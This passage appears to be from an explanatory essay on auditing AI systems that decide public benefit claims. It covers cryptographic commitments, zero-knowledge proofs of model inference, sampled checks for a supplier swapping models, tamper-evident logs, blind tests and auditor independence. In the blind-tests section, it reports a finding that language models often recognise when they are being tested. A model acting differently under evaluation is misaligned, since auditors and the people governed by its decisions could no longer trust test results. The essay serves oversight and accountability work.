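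The rules would require different things of the office in those 60 days. If its yearly audit were still in date, the office would have to do nothing. Under Canada's directive, it might argue that the system still does the same job, so only the scheduled review applies. Under the AI Act, the need for a new assessment would depend on whether the maker had foreseen the change. Caputo's trigger would probably require a revised dossier and a public notice, which the office could finish in time. It could not finish a full rule amendment, since American agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days for public comments alone. If the new model changes what the rule means in practice, the office would have to send the affected claims to officials until the amendment procedure is over.

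Many offices would have less time. Together AI promises two to three weeks' notice before it removes a model, and three days' notice before it redirects requests to another. Facchini also records that Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026. An interruption that long would delay about 2,700 of the office's decisions, unless the office had already tested a second model or kept enough officials to decide the claims.

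## How can an auditor know that the system tested is the system in use?

Even an audit from last week may not apply to a claim decided today. A different version of the system may have decided the claim, or the tested version may handle real claims differently than it handled the auditor's test files.

Elections show how the system in use can differ from the one tested. Many American jurisdictions require certification of voting software before polling places use it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) reports that in many cases polling places ran newer versions that the certification did not cover, because of pressure for new features or repairs.

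The second problem can arise without any update. Suppose an auditor sends typed files to a test copy of the housing agent, while real claimants send photographs of letters, which a scanning program turns into text. If the program drops the line showing that 3,000 euros belong to the sister, the agent will refuse a claim that the test copy would have approved.

### Sealing the rule in advance

Kroll and colleagues combine two cryptographic tools to let an authority prove that it used the same rule for everyone, and that it set the rule before it knew who would apply, without having to publish the rule.

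A *cryptographic commitment* works like a sealed envelope. A program turns a document $m$ and a secret random number $r$ into a short fingerprint,

$$c=H(m,r),$$

which the authority publishes. Nobody can work out the document from the fingerprint, and the authority can't find a different document that produces the same one. If a court later wants to see the document, the authority hands over $m$ and $r$, and the court recalculates $c$. The random number matters because the contents of a benefits file are easy to guess. Without it, a neighbour could calculate the fingerprint of "savings 11,000, refused" and look for it in the published list.

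A commitment shows that the rule existed on a certain date, but not that the authority used it. To show that it did, the authority adds a *zero-knowledge proof*, data that lets anyone check that a calculation was correct without seeing the secret inputs. The authority commits to the rule, the applicant's data and the outcome, then proves that applying the rule to the data gives the outcome.

Many such proofs turn the calculation into equations between polynomials and test them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. If $d$ is a million and there are $2^{61}$ possible points, a false equation has less than a one in two trillion chance of passing the test.

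The paper applies these tools to the lottery in which the US State Department gives out 50,000 visas a year. The department groups applicants by region, puts each group in random order and selects a calculated number from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect that the department favours people who have secretly helped the United States, and winners may face reprisals as a result. Publishing the software would not show whether a draw was fair, because the software takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system and nobody can repeat the draw. Publishing the applications would also violate the applicants' privacy.

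Under the proposed design, the department commits to its code and to a random number of its choice before applications open. It also commits to the contents of every application. A public ceremony, like a state lottery draw, then produces a second random number. The program combines both numbers with each application to determine the order. Because the department can't control the second number or change its own choices afterwards, it can't rerun the draw until a favoured person wins. It then publishes the results with a proof that they came from the committed code and applications.

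The department could still add invented applicants and give their places to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to rule out, although research on secure voting offers methods for doing so. A proof also would not have prevented the programming errors that led the department to announce incorrect results in the lottery for the 2012 visas. It would have confirmed that the faulty program produced the faulty list. Somebody would have had to compare the code with the statute to find the errors, which the proposal also requires.

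### What a proof costs

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to modern neural networks with a system called ZKAudit. A company commits to its training data and its model, and proves that it trained the model on that data. Other people can then ask questions about the hidden model and get answers with proofs.

In tests of ZKAudit, checking whether a small film recommender was suppressing a film cost up to 10.59 dollars, and a copyright check on about 1,000 training images cost 108 dollars. The most thorough audit, which trained the recommender twice to compare the results, cost 8,456 dollars. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights, and it doesn't protect against someone manipulating the training data.

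For simple models, an authority could already prove every decision. In Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues' *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a proof for a logistic regression took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. That is around 100,000 times as long as running the model, but proving the decisions on the housing office's 52,000 claims a year would take less than nine hours of computing.

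Proving what a language model computed is much harder. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so proving a 2,000-token answer one pass at a time would take about 18 days, according to an estimate in *DiFR* (2025).

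Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. One proves 86 to 174 pieces a minute, but only on very small models. A company claims 53 pieces a second for a model with 31 billion weights. At that speed, proving a 500-piece letter would take under ten seconds. Xia and colleagues warn that this figure comes from the company's blog and has not been peer reviewed. None of the systems they list proves answers from the kind of large closed model an agency might rent, and only the supplier could produce such proofs.

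Proving less takes less computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor choose texts and have the owner prove the sealed model's score on them. The parts of the calculation it covers take about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-piece text. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) opens only one path through the network for inspection. This takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof on the same model.

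Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, have the supplier prove only a few of its answers. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and asks for proofs after receiving the answers. Because rounding differs between runs, the supplier proves how far its calculation was from the sealed model's, and doesn't have to show an exact match. Suppose the supplier uses a different model for a share $\alpha$ of requests, and each check of such an answer exposes it with probability $d$. The chance of catching the supplier in $N$ requests is

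$$1-(1-\alpha d)^N.$$

With $\alpha=10\%$ and a deliberately pessimistic $d=1\%$, about 3,000 requests give a 95% chance. The method reduced the number of requests the service could handle by only about 1%.

It assumes a supplier that cheats to save money and therefore cheats often. If $\alpha$ is 1%, the auditor needs about 30,000 requests. Sampling also gives poor protection when a single decision is worth a bribe, as in Albania's tenders, where the authority needs reliable evidence for every decision.

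### Logs, replays and blind tests

A *tamper-evident log* provides some of that evidence at almost no cost. Each entry records the claim, the decision, the version of the system and its instructions, and the log links the entries by calculating

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\text{entry}_i).$$

If someone edits entry 400, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. The office publishes the latest fingerprint each evening, or files it with a court, so that the office can't rebuild the chain unnoticed. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) combines such records with zero-knowledge proofs, so that outsiders can check secret data against secret rules without seeing either, and nobody can backdate an entry.

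A preserved log entry can still be false, so the auditor has to compare the log with records held outside the system. The auditor can use bank transfers to check whether the log omits payments, and receipts sent to claimants to check whether it omits refusals.

The auditor can also rerun a random sample of logged decisions on the approved version. The office should learn which cases were sampled only after it has published the fingerprint. If the approved version always gives the same output for the same input, 299 matching reruns rule out a difference in 1% or more of the decisions with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for the reference set.

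Random choices weaken this check. Kroll and colleagues point out that if a decision depends on a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, nobody can show that a result based on tails was improper. They recommend recording the seed, the number from which the program derives its random choices, so that an auditor can repeat them. With a language model, the supplier also has to control rounding differences. Otherwise the auditor has to run each case several times and can draw conclusions only about the whole sample. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the auditor can't rerun the cases at all.

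Special hardware can confirm which program is running, because a protected part of the chip signs a statement identifying the program inside it. Guo and colleagues report that this reduces speed by about 20% on one common AI chip. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses such hardware to run audits without exposing the model or the test data, but users still have to trust the hardware's maker. Scaramuzza and colleagues stress that a zero-knowledge proof made for an audit covers the sealed model and not necessarily the live service, so the hardware check complements such proofs.

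An auditor can run blind tests by submitting invented applications through the normal website, with matching entries in the tax and bank data, and having a few trusted officials stop any payments. These tests check the whole route a claim takes, including the scanner. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that leading language models can often recognise when they are being tested, so good results in an announced test may not carry over to ordinary use.

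The auditor then puts the same cases through the announced test. Suppose the agent wrongly decides 8 of 200 cases in the announced test and 22 of 200 through the website. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred tries. The cause might be a different version, a bad scanner or a model that responds differently to tests, and the log should help the auditor tell these apart.

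### What different kinds of access allow

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor needs at least the ability to send queries. The auditor can then test situations that have not yet come up, and repeat the test after the developer redesigns the model. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, but this is true only if the queries reach the same version by the same route as real claims.

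| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the system answers chosen cases today | Which version decided earlier claims, and why an answer changed |
| Queries and records | Whether past decisions match the approved version | Whether the records are complete, and how the system would handle unusual cases |
| Queries, records and the model itself | Also the causes of some faults, and weaknesses that queries miss | Whether this model made the past decisions, if the records are unreliable |

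*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) explains that auditors who have the weights can attack the model more effectively, study its inner workings and retrain it to see what it might do. Documents and internal test results help them decide where to look. But a copy of the weights doesn't show which weights the supplier used on a given day. To find that out, an auditor who can get either the weights or the records, but not both, should ask for the records.

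### Reasons for secrecy

People in Spain have argued for years about access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish foundation, first asked for it in 2018. A year later, still without the code, it showed that BOSCO was refusing people who qualified, according to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

The Spanish government refused to release the code. A court upheld the refusal in 2024, relying on a government report that said attackers with the code might reach the tax agency's data, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024). Civio (2025), which won the case on appeal, reports that the Supreme Court ordered the code's release in September 2025 and held that neither national security nor intellectual property justified total secrecy. *Hidden automated decisions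 for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Civio was preparing requests for other algorithms, including some in social security.

The case for secrecy was weak here because BOSCO checks conditions for a public benefit, and people are entitled to know those conditions. It is stronger for software that selects tax returns for inspection, because cheats who knew which entries attract attention would change them. This justifies keeping the selection rules from the public, but not from an auditor who is bound to secrecy. An auditor can also read claimants' files inside the office without taking copies away. A supplier's trade secrets deserve some protection, but an agency can make the auditor's access a condition of the contract.

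Publishing the code also doesn't let a refused applicant tell whether the published version handled her case. Public code and a tamper-evident log together would serve her better than either alone.

### Who is independent enough?

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues doubt that an auditor trusted by both sides is usually available, because the work requires rare skills, strong security and access to trade secrets. Governments have an advantage over private customers because a legislature can give an auditor the legal power to inspect.

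A national audit office doesn't depend on the benefits agency for its income and can report to parliament, but it may lack engineers and may report late. Michigan's state auditor published findings on MiDAS, the unemployment fraud system, eight months after the automatic accusations had stopped. An expert appointed by a court can have the judge order the agency to open its commitments, but only after somebody has sued, and usually only for that dispute. A private firm may have the skills and be able to start quickly, but if the agency chooses and pays it, the firm has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the next contract.

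The best arrangement is probably for the audit office to hire the firm, draw the samples itself and publish the report without needing the agency's consent. The firm should not also work for the supplier.

### When the approved system is wrong

Proving that the approved system made a decision doesn't show that anyone should have approved it. Kroll and colleagues say this about their own method. They suggest also proving some further properties, such as that a program never used an applicant's sex, or that it would have reached the same result if the applicant's sex had been different.

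Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes are often in society rather than in the code. Amsterdam, for example, could have proved that its welfare model did not use nationality, yet the first version still wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality more often than others.

Robodebt could have passed a stricter check even though it produced unlawful debts. If Australia's government had sealed the averaging rule in 2015 and attached to each debt a valid proof that the rule had been followed, an auditor comparing the software with the approved rule would have found no deviation.
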